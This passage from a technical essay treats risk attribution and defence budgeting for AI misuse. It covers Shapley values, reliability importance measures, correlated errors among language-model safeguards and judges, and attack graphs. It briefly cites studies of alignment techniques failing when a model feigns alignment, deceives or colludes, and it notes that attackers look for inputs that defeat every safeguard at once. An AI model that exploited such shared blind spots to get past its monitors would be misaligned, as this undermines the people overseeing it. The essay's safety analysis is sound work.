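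The outage doesn't appear in any of these attributions, yet removing it would cut joint failures by a factor of 19, to 0.28%. Halving the filter's independent failures would cut joint failures by only 2.5%, to 5.13%, and eliminating those independent failures would still leave joint failures at 5%. A manager who bought a better filter because its attribution was 78% would therefore barely reduce joint failures.

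Attack steps usually happen in a fixed order, which determines the order of the factors in the chain but doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled groups making a biological agent in two laboratory stages, the chain is 0.5 × 0.68. The first stage gets 64% of the surprisal and the second 36%, although the two stages are equally hard for any given group. The second looks easier because the first has already stopped most of the unskilled groups.

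### Making the common cause a factor

The obvious remedy is to give the common cause its own place in the model. If c is the probability of an outage, and a and b are the probabilities that the filter and the monitor fail without one, the risk is

$$R=c+(1-c)\,ab.$$

The risk here is a sum of two pathways and is still multilinear, so the usual raw-scale Shapley formula works. With an all-zero baseline, the outage gets 95% of the risk and each safeguard gets 2.5%. That baseline splits the risk of a single chain equally among its factors, whatever their probabilities, but it is informative here because the outage can cause the harm without the other two factors.

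Nuclear engineers have long modelled common causes this way. In a fault tree for the two safeguards, one combination of failures leading to harm would be the filter and the monitor failing separately, and the other would be the outage alone. When engineers can't list every shared cause, they often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes that disable all similar components. If each of two components fails with probability Q, both fail with a probability of about

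$$\beta Q+\bigl[(1-\beta)Q\bigr]^2.$$

Common causes matter more as components become more reliable. If Q is 0.001 and β is only 0.1, both components fail about once in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, it would be about once in a million. Nearly all of the risk comes from the common causes, and better components can reduce it only if they are also less exposed to those causes.

Estimating β requires records of past failures. Nuclear engineers can draw on records from many similar pumps and valves, but AI safeguards change every few months. Jackson and colleagues also point out that classical methods assume engineers can identify in advance the ways a system may fail, an assumption that fits language models poorly.

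Touzet and colleagues discuss two tools that handle dependence more generally. Bayesian networks represent which events influence which others, and copulas join separate probability distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence. Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks because they make the causal structure explicit, but warn that the calculations grow quickly and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers.

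### Dividing responsibility after an incident

Some versions of the Shapley value try to handle dependence directly. Suppose a harmful request gets past both safeguards during an outage. A red light on the operators' dashboard was on, as it is during every outage and at no other time. Before anyone knew any of this, the probability that both safeguards would fail was 5.3%. It is now 100%, which leaves an increase of 94.7 percentage points to divide among the outage, the light, the filter and the monitor.

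| Version of the Shapley value | Outage | Light | Filter | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Causal | 65% | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Asymmetric | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Marginal* Shapley values don't use the known facts to update the probabilities of the unknown ones. Learning that the filter failed therefore raises the probability of joint failure only to 10%, the monitor's overall failure rate. The outage and the light get zero attribution, because joint failure is defined by the filter and the monitor alone. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this approach amounts to assuming that no input causes any other. It describes the effect of changing a model's inputs, which may differ from the effect of changing the things those inputs represent.

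*Conditional* Shapley values use everything that can be inferred from the known facts. Learning that the filter failed now raises the probability to 52.6%, and learning of the outage raises it to 100%. Learning that the light was on also raises it to 100%, so the light gets as much credit as the outage. Sundararajan and Najmi criticised this weakness.

*Causal* Shapley values use the probability of joint failure if someone had deliberately brought about the facts in question. Switching on the light would not affect the safeguards, so the light gets no credit. Sabotaging the filter would raise the probability to 10%, and shutting down the service would raise it to 100%. *Asymmetric* Shapley values keep the conditional probabilities but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The outage therefore always comes first and gets all the credit.

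Causal values seem the best of the four for deciding what to fix. Asymmetric values suit finding a root cause, but the answer depends on how far back the analyst traces the causes. If a storm that always knocks out the service had caused this outage, adding the storm to the list would give it the whole 100% and the outage 0%. Asymmetric values also give up the symmetry axiom, since conditional probabilities alone can't distinguish the outage from the light.

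Both the causal and the asymmetric versions require someone to know what causes what. Records in which the light and the outage always occur together can't show which one causes the other. No version can assign credit to a common cause that nobody has listed as a factor.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

An outage is easy to identify, but when both safeguards are language models, the common cause may be a blind spot that nobody has noticed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines the use of AI models to write, defend and test software, calls vendor labels "weak evidence of independence". Different companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes adapt the same base models and use the same test suites.

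Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

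Random choice is a lenient comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to attractive distractors. People might well make the same mistakes, but a developer who uses a second model to check the first would still miss the errors they share.

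In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for another source of apparent agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so their measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy predicts. They too find that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also used nine models to grade the answers of 39 others and found, even after controlling for accuracy, that the graders favoured models similar to themselves.

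Combining models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and no combination beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three versions of a program cut the mean number of failures from about 387 to 131. A mean is easier to beat than the best single model, but a developer may not know in advance which model is best.

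Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

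independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. This count is more relevant to safeguards than the result of a vote, because a harmful request usually has to get past every safeguard. People disagreed on some items, so a "wrong" answer may only have been a minority view. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors.

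### Correlation is only part of joint failure

If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the outage example, ρ is 0.47. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to test the common advice to choose a checker from a different model family. They gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families and used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher,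 at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each checker's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces joint errors to 6.8%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

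With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and each pair fails together 1% of the time, as it would if the two were independent. The rate at which all three fail together could still be 0% if no request defeats all three, 0.1% if the three are completely independent, or 1% if every request that defeats two also defeats the third.

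Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and finds that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the models' pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%, and Chen attributes the difference to a group of problems that defeat every model. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few errors in the official answers would also appear as failures by every model. Even so, an analyst modeling AI safeguards with this standard copula could easily understate the risk that all of them fail.

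None of these experiments involved an attacker. Someone trying to get past several safeguards will look for requests that defeat all of them, so failures in a real attack are probably more correlated than errors on test questions.

### Shared failure modes of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Partial correlation can be almost as bad. If a common cause like the outage had a 5% chance of disabling every technique, all ten would fail together 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% if there were only two.

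They check seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current training, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalised dangerously to new situations.

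Among the cheaper techniques, the most complementary pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only weakness the table lists for both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable. For example, they mark another technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also can't supply a value for β, because knowing that techniques share a weakness isn't enough to determine how likely they are to fail together.

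Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques that fail in the usual ways. For example, suppose the developer replaced the monitor with one that missed 30% of harmful requests, three times as many as the current monitor, but failed independently of the filter. Joint failures would drop from 5.3% to 3%.

### Estimates that move together

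Correlation can also come from uncertainty about the numbers. Suppose one expert gives two steps of an attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the first expert's risk is 0.81 and the second's is 0.01, so the average risk is 0.41. The difference is the covariance of the two estimates:

$$E[XY]=E[X]\,E[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=0.25+0.16.$$

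Each expert may consider the steps independent, but the estimates are correlated across experts because the experts disagree about something that affects both steps, such as how capable the attackers are. The error from multiplying the average estimates grows with the number of steps. With five steps and the same two opinions, the product of the averages is 0.03, while the average of the experts' own products is 0.30.

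An attribution computed from average factors therefore adds up to the wrong total. In the invented three-step attack, suppose the new model's assistance probability of 0.4 and success probability of 0.5 are each the average of two experts' estimates. One expert thinks the new model is no more useful to attackers than the old one, and gives 0.1 for assistance and 0.2 for success. The other gives 0.7 and 0.8. Both put the probability of an attempt at 0.6 and agree on the old model's probabilities.

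| Factor | Shapley value from average factors | Average of the experts' Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.0095 | 0.0125 |
| Assistance | 0.0585 | 0.0840 |
| Success | 0.0420 | 0.0675 |
| Total rise | 0.1100 | 0.1640 |

The first column leaves out a third of the expected rise. The second column is the average of complete attributions computed separately for each expert, which gives the right total because Shapley values are linear. The percentage shares barely change, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the mistake. An analyst who runs a simulation should likewise keep each expert's estimates together, because drawing assistance from one expert and success from another at random would produce the total of 0.11 again. The same choice arises in the nine cyber-attack models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues.

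Averaging log gains works less well because it understates the expected risk. The first expert's risk is 1.2 times the baseline and the second's is 33.6 times, so the expected risk is 17.4 times the baseline, but the average log gains add up to the logarithm of 6.3. Applying LMDI to each expert separately and then averaging the results avoids this.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the damage (consequence). One of Cox's objections is that it doesn't adjust for correlations among the three factors. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*,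 add that such correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of targets.

When threat and vulnerability are correlated, multiplying their averages can rank targets in the wrong order. Suppose a port's threat and vulnerability are both 0.9 when its patrol boats are away, which is half the time, and both 0.1 otherwise. A railway station's threat and vulnerability are always 0.6, and an attack on either target would do the same damage. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25 for the port and 0.36 for the station, so the station would get protection first. But the port's actual risk is higher than the station's, at 0.41, because its threat and vulnerability are high at the same time.

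The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) defines vulnerability as a conditional probability, the chance that protection fails when a particular hazard strikes, rather than as an average. For the port, that probability is 0.82, which gives the correct product of 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The objection about correlation therefore applies to how people fill in the formula. But the corrected number is hard to interpret. The port's defences would fail against 82% of actual attacks mainly because attackers wait for the boats to leave, so an attribution would assign to the walls and guards some of the risk that comes from the attackers' timing.

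Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain where such correlations come from. An attacker who waits for a good opportunity will attack less often and succeed more often than an impatient one. In their main example, plan A has a 0.3 probability of success and plan B has 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for B alone, or to 200,000 for both plans. Since B looks better to the attacker, a conventional analysis favours defending only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves 576,000.

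Cox's remedy is to model the attacker's best response to each possible defence, instead of assigning fixed probabilities to attacks. An attribution with fixed factors can't reflect these responses.

### Shapley effects

When estimates are uncertain, an analyst may also want to know which ones are responsible for the spread in the final risk. This is the subject of sensitivity analysis. The value of a set of inputs is the variance in the output that they explain,

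$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr),$$

and the resulting Shapley values are called *Shapley effects*. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, credit Song, Nelson and Staum with proposing them for correlated inputs. An older method could give an input negative importance, so that an input the function ignored might outrank one it used. Shapley effects are never negative. They also work when some combinations of inputs can't occur, such as a turtle that is both male and carrying eggs.

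An input that the function ignores can still get credit. Suppose the output is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₂ explains ρ² of the variance if x₁ is unknown, and nothing more if x₁ is already known. Averaging these two amounts gives x₂ an effect of ρ²/2, or 32% of the variance if ρ is 0.8. Owen and Prieur accept this result, but *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls credit for such proxies "undesirable".

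Which view is right depends on what the analyst will do with the answer. Suppose x₁ is how much an AI model would help an attacker and x₂ is its score on a laboratory test. Giving the score 32% makes sense when the analyst is deciding what to measure, because testing the model would reduce the uncertainty. When the analyst is deciding what to change, the score's share should be zero, because training the model to do badly on the test wouldn't make it less useful to attackers. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that each Shapley effect combines an input's interactions with its correlations, so a large effect may come from interactions rather than correlations.

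The logarithm of a chain's risk is a sum, so we can also divide its variance among the terms. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, show that if the value of a set of terms is the variance of their sum, each term's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. This is much easier to compute than Shapley effects, but it can give a very different answer. Suppose one expert puts assistance at 0.2 and success at 0.6, and another puts them at 0.8 and 0.3. By covariance, assistance gets 200% of the variance and success gets −100%, because the disagreement about success partly cancels the disagreement about assistance. Shapley effects give each factor 50%, because learning the true value of either would show which expert was right.

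## From attribution to mitigation spending

Suppose the developer in the invented attack has $3 million for safeguards. The log gains attribute 7% of the rise in risk to attempts, 56% to assistance and 37% to success. These shares don't show how to divide the money, because they don't measure how much a dollar would change each factor.

Halving any factor in a chain halves the risk. Cutting attempts from 0.6 to 0.3, assistance from 0.4 to 0.2, or success from 0.5 to 0.25 would each reduce the risk from 0.12 to 0.06, even though assistance has almost eight times the attributed share of attempts. If the three cuts differ in cost, the developer should fund the cheapest first. Developers should compare measures by *mitigation value*, the fall in total risk that a specific measure produces relative to its cost.

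### Importance measures

Reliability engineers rank the parts of a risk model with their own scores, called *importance measures*. Four are in common use. Let R be the risk, pᵢ the probability of step i, and R(pᵢ = 1) and R(pᵢ = 0) the risk if the step were certain or impossible.

- *Birnbaum importance* is the rate at which the risk changes with pᵢ. Since the risk is a straight-line function of each probability, this rate equals R(pᵢ = 1) − R(pᵢ = 0).
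- *Fussell-Vesely importance* uses minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. It is the probability, given that the harm has happened, that at least one minimal cut set containing step i has occurred.
- *Risk achievement worth* is R(pᵢ = 1)/R, the multiple by which the risk would grow if nothing stood in the way at step i.
- *Risk reduction worth* is R/R(pᵢ = 0), the multiple by which the risk would shrink if step i became impossible.

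For the new model's values, they are as follows.

| Step | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.20 | 1 | 1.67 | infinite |
| Assistance | 0.30 | 1 | 2.50 | infinite |
| Success | 0.24 | 1 | 2.00 | infinite |

A single chain has only one minimal cut set, which contains every step, so Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is 1 for every step and can't rank them. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) note in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that risk reduction worth equals 1/(1 − FV), so it can't rank them either. The other two measures equal R/pᵢ and 1/pᵢ in a chain, so they always rank the least likely step first, as surprisal shares do.

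In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) intended risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. Assistance has a risk achievement worth of 2.5, which means that the risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.30 if the model helped everyone who asked. That is a good reason to keep the existing refusals working, but it does not show that a second filter would be worth its price.

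With more than one pathway, importance measures can rank the probabilities differently. In the earlier example with two routes, the risk was xy + z, with x and y at 0.5 and z at 0.11. Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.69 for x and y and 0.31 for z, while Birnbaum importance is 0.5 for x and y and 1 for z. A mitigation that subtracts 0.01 from one probability reduces the risk most when applied to z. If it instead halves one probability, it works best on x or y, where it removes 0.125 from the risk rather than 0.055. Which ranking to use therefore depends on whether the available mitigations reduce a probability by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion.

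Money enters through a formula in Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events*, a set of lecture slides. When some parameter affects the risk only through one event, the sensitivity of the risk to that parameter is the event's Birnbaum importance times the parameter's effect on the event's probability. If the parameter is xᵢ, the money spent on step i, then

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i}\times\frac{dp_i}{dx_i}.$$

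Anyone with the risk model can calculate the first term on the right, but the second term has to come from evidence about safeguards, not from an attribution or importance measure.

### The best split in a simple case

Suppose each dollar spent on a step removes a fixed proportion of whatever probability remains, so that pᵢ falls as exp(−sᵢxᵢ). The number sᵢ measures how well the step responds to money. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, a paper on defending power grids and factories, use the same formula. The risk after spending is

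$$R(x)=R_0\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_ix_i\Bigr),$$

where R₀ is the risk before spending. Minimising it means making the sum of sᵢxᵢ as large as possible while the xᵢ add up to the budget B. That sum can't exceed B times the largest sᵢ, and it reaches this limit only if all the money goes to the step with the largest sᵢ. (If two steps tie for the largest, any split between them is equally good.) The current probabilities and the baseline don't affect the answer.

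Let s be 0.7 for attempts, 0.2 for assistance and 0.1 for success, per million dollars. The first million would then cut attempts by half, assistance by 18% or success by 10%. The table shows the effect of different ways of dividing the $3 million.

| Rule for dividing the money | Attempt ($m) | Assistance ($m) | Success ($m) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the largest s | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
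| Achievable-baseline shares | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Equal amounts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Surprisal shares | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.051 |
| Log-gain shares | 0.22 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.066 |

Dividing the budget by log-gain share leaves about 4.5 times as much risk as the best split, and more than dividing it equally, which requires no analysis. Shares based on an achievable baseline do well here because the step whose probability can fall furthest also happens to respond best to spending.

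Spending by log-gain share isn't always worse than spending equal amounts. If the values of s for attempts and success were swapped, spending by log-gain share would leave 0.039, compared with 0.044 for equal amounts, and the best split would put everything on success. The attribution would be the same as before, so a developer can't use it to determine which situation applies.

### When proportional spending is right

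There is a case in which dividing the budget in proportion to an attribution is optimal. Suppose that spending xᵢ on step i lowers the logarithm of its probability by aᵢ ln xᵢ. Each doubling of the spending then multiplies the probability by the same number, 2 to the power −aᵢ. An extra dollar on step i adds aᵢ/xᵢ to the total reduction. If this rate were higher for one step than for another, moving money to the first would lower the risk, so at the optimum the rate is the same everywhere. Hence

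$$x_i=B\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

If the aᵢ are proportional to the shares in an attribution, the best budget has the same proportions as the attribution. For the log gains, doubling spending would have to reduce the logarithm of assistance 7.6 times as much as that of attempts. An exact match would be a coincidence, because the log gains measure how the new model changed each step, whereas the aᵢ measure what safeguards can do. A weaker link is arguable, since the rise in assistance came from the developer's own model and the developer may be well placed to reverse it.

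The formula also breaks down for small amounts, since ln xᵢ is negative when xᵢ is below one unit of money. Replacing it with cᵢ ln(1 + xᵢ) avoids this and models diminishing returns more realistically. Let the cᵢ be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with money in millions, so that the first dollars are as effective as in the earlier example. The return on attempts is now 0.7/(1 + x), which drops to 0.2, the starting return on assistance, once the developer has spent $2.5 million on attempts. Further money is split between the two steps. A budget of $3 million gives $2.89 million to attempts and $0.11 million to assistance, and success gets nothing until the budget exceeds $7 million. For very large budgets, the split approaches 7 : 2 : 1, the proportions of the cᵢ rather than of any attribution.

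Once a step reaches its floor, further spending should also move to the next step. With the original exponential formula and the achievable baseline's values (0.06, 0.3 and 0.45) as floors, attempts reach their floor after $3.29 million, assistance after another $1.44 million and success after another $1.05 million. A developer with $4 million should therefore spend $3.29 million on attempts and the remaining $0.71 million on assistance.

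A floor limits how much is worth spending on a step, but it doesn't change the order in which the developer should fund the steps. If s for assistance were 0.9, assistance would have an achievable-baseline share of only 11%, but the developer should still fund it first, because $0.32 million would bring it to its floor.

### Attack graphs

Computer-security researchers have studied this allocation problem on *attack graphs*, maps in which each arrow is a step an intruder can take from one compromised machine to another. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) assume that the intruder takes the route most likely to succeed. If spending is equally effective at every step, a route's probability of success depends only on the total spent on it, so any division of the budget along a single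 chain would be equally good.

When an intruder can take several routes, the steps common to all of them are the best place to spend. Suppose an intruder must pass an entry step, then one of two parallel routes of two steps each, and then a final step. The intruder passes each step with probability exp(−x), where x is the amount the defender spends on it. Spending a whole budget of 3 on the entry step or the final step leaves a risk of exp(−3), or 0.050. Spreading it evenly over all six steps puts only 2 on the four steps the intruder must pass, and leaves a risk of 0.135. A dollar spent on one parallel route is wasted unless the defender also spends a dollar on the other, since the intruder will take the weaker one. Parallel steps would be a better buy only if spending on them were more than twice as effective as spending on the shared steps.

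The *minimum cut* is the smallest set of steps whose removal would block every route. The general result is that dividing the whole budget B equally among the steps in the minimum cut is optimal if all steps respond equally well to money and all routes start out equally likely to succeed. A graph whose minimum cut has N steps also has N routes with no steps in common. At least one of those routes must receive no more than B/N, so no allocation can guarantee more than B/N on the intruder's best route. Spending B/N on each step in the cut reaches this limit because every route includes at least one of those steps.

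People who misjudge probabilities will spread the money more thinly. In a standard formula from behavioural economics, a person perceives the probability p as exp(−(−ln p)^α), where α = 1 means perfect perception and smaller values mean more distortion. With α below 1, the first dollar spent on an undefended step appears to accomplish much more than it does. In the six-step example with α = 0.5, a defender would put a third of the budget on each shared step and a twelfth on each of the four parallel steps. The intruder's best route then gets five sixths of the budget, which leaves a risk of 0.082 instead of 0.050.

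### What people do with a defence budget

To study how people allocate defences, Abdallah and colleagues gave 145 Purdue University students 24 units each to distribute over simple attack graphs, with ten rounds on each graph and a cash prize for stopping the attack. On a graph where the best choice was to put all 24 units on a shared step, 27% of the students did so. Another graph had a link between two routes that was never worth defending, and 29% left it undefended. Over the ten rounds, the average allocation to the shared step rose by about one unit, with 32% of the students improving and 27% getting worse.

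In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) found similar results in a separate experiment, analysing the choices of 87 students on five graphs. On two graphs where the whole budget belonged on the shared step, 26.4% and 16.1% of the students put it all there. On the first of these, the best choice would stop 73% of attacks, while an even spread would stop about 55%. On a graph with a useless link, 46% of the students gave that link more than one unit on average.

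Spreading the money is sometimes optimal. Woods and colleagues also tested a graph on which the first unit spent on any step was especially effective, and the best allocation there was 15.64 units on the shared step and 2.09 on each of the other four. However, on all three graphs with a shared step, about 40% of the students gave that step less than even a severe misperception of probabilities could explain. Many seem to have divided the money among the available options, and some preferred to stop the attacker as early or as late as possible.

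There is only weak evidence that security professionals do better than students. *MORSHED* (Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 13 studies that compared the two groups. Nine found no difference, and only one found that the professionals' behaviour was closer to theory.

Most of these students spread their budgets too widely, even though their instructions explained how units of defence changed each probability, which an attribution does not show. They were not shown an attribution, and a chart that assigns a positive share to every step would probably have encouraged them to spread their budgets even more widely.

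A defender sometimes can't spend money on the best step because someone else controls that step. Abdallah and colleagues simulated an electricity system with two defenders, one responsible for a solar generator and the other for a charging station. When one defender held only 20% of the combined budget, letting both spend anywhere in the system cut the total loss by 88.5%. In the invented attack, the developer controls access to the model and its refusals, but hospitals or power companies may control the defences that determine whether the attack succeeds. If spending on those defences would reduce the risk most, the developer's best option may be to pay for them.

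### Rankings and portfolios

Many organisations score their risks or safeguards separately and then fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares this with choosing the set of measures that gives the greatest total benefit. The two methods conflict when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated, which Cox says is common. A ranking scores each measure separately, so it can't account for correlations or diversify the spending.

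For example, suppose the developer can afford two of three equally priced measures against the invented attack. The first two act on attempts and on assistance, and both rely on the same untested method of detecting malicious users. The method has a probability of one half of working, and if it does, each measure cuts its factor to a tenth. The third measure acts on success. It also works with probability one half, independently of the others, but cuts its factor only to a fifth.

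Each of the first two measures alone would lower the expected risk from 0.12 to 0.066, and the third alone would lower it to 0.072, so the first two rank highest and are chosen. But half the time neither of those works, so together they would lower the expected risk only to 0.061. Combining either one with the third would lower it to 0.040. Common causes therefore matter for choosing measures as well as for estimating the risk, and a more precise ranking of individual measures would still lead to the worse pair.

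Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, compared two ways of choosing safety measures for the airlock of a Canadian-designed nuclear reactor. One was to pick measures by importance ranking, and the other was to search for the combination that minimised the probability of failure within each budget. The optimised combinations left considerably less risk than the ranked measures at several levels of cost. In a related presentation, *Portfolio optimization of risk management actions in safety critical systems*, Mancuso gives a simpler reason to distrust such rankings: they leave out cost and feasibility.

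### Inferring the effect of a change

Even without considering cost, an attribution can fail to show which way the risk would move if a factor changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this failure can be severe for machine-learning models. The paper studies methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, and *linear*, meaning that when the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP scores and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

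Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the output, and has only the attribution to go on. Define sensitivity and specificity as the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for models of the two kinds. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss scores 50% on both, and always giving the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. No test based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better than this kind of guessing.

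The proof relies on the distance between the current input and the baseline. Whatever the model's behaviour near the current input, such as a rising line, you can make the attribution equal any number you like by changing the model only at inputs far away. A model that rises near the current input can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there.

This requires a class of models flexible enough to include such constructions, such as neural networks. A chain is a known product of probabilities and lacks that flexibility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result for much simpler functions, of the form axⁿ − x. When a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline meets certain conditions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the function between 25% and 50% of the time.

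The sign of a share can also mislead in a chain. A factor that has fallen since the baseline has a negative share, as when a better filter partly offsets a more capable model. Halving that factor now would still halve the risk, so the negative share doesn't mean that the step needs no more attention or that it now protects people.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost all of the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input, such as taking the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

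Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. For a neural network, this can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. For the invented attack, testing each proposed change takes two multiplications, so there is little reason to infer the effect from an attribution.

### Attackers who switch

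The calculations for the invented attack have all assumed that anyone the developer turns away gives up. Spending the whole $3 million on reducing attempts would turn away about 527 of every 1,000 would-be attackers. Suppose these people try another AI tool instead, while those the model refuses still give up. If 5% of those turned away succeed with the other tool, there will be about 41 successful attacks instead of 15. If 20% succeed, the same rate as among people who ask the new model, the spending prevents no attacks. Defences at the targets are less vulnerable to this problem, because they may work whichever tool an attacker uses.

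An intruder's ability to switch routes also limits how much is worth spending on any one of them. Suppose an intruder chooses between phishing, which works with probability 0.3, and a software exploit, which works with probability 0.2, and that each $1 million spent on a route multiplies its probability by exp(−1). Spending a $1 million budget entirely on phishing would cut its probability to 0.11, but the intruder would switch to the exploit, leaving a risk of 0.2. It is better to spend $0.41 million on phishing, which makes the two routes equally likely to succeed, and then divide the rest equally between them, which reduces the risk to 0.149.

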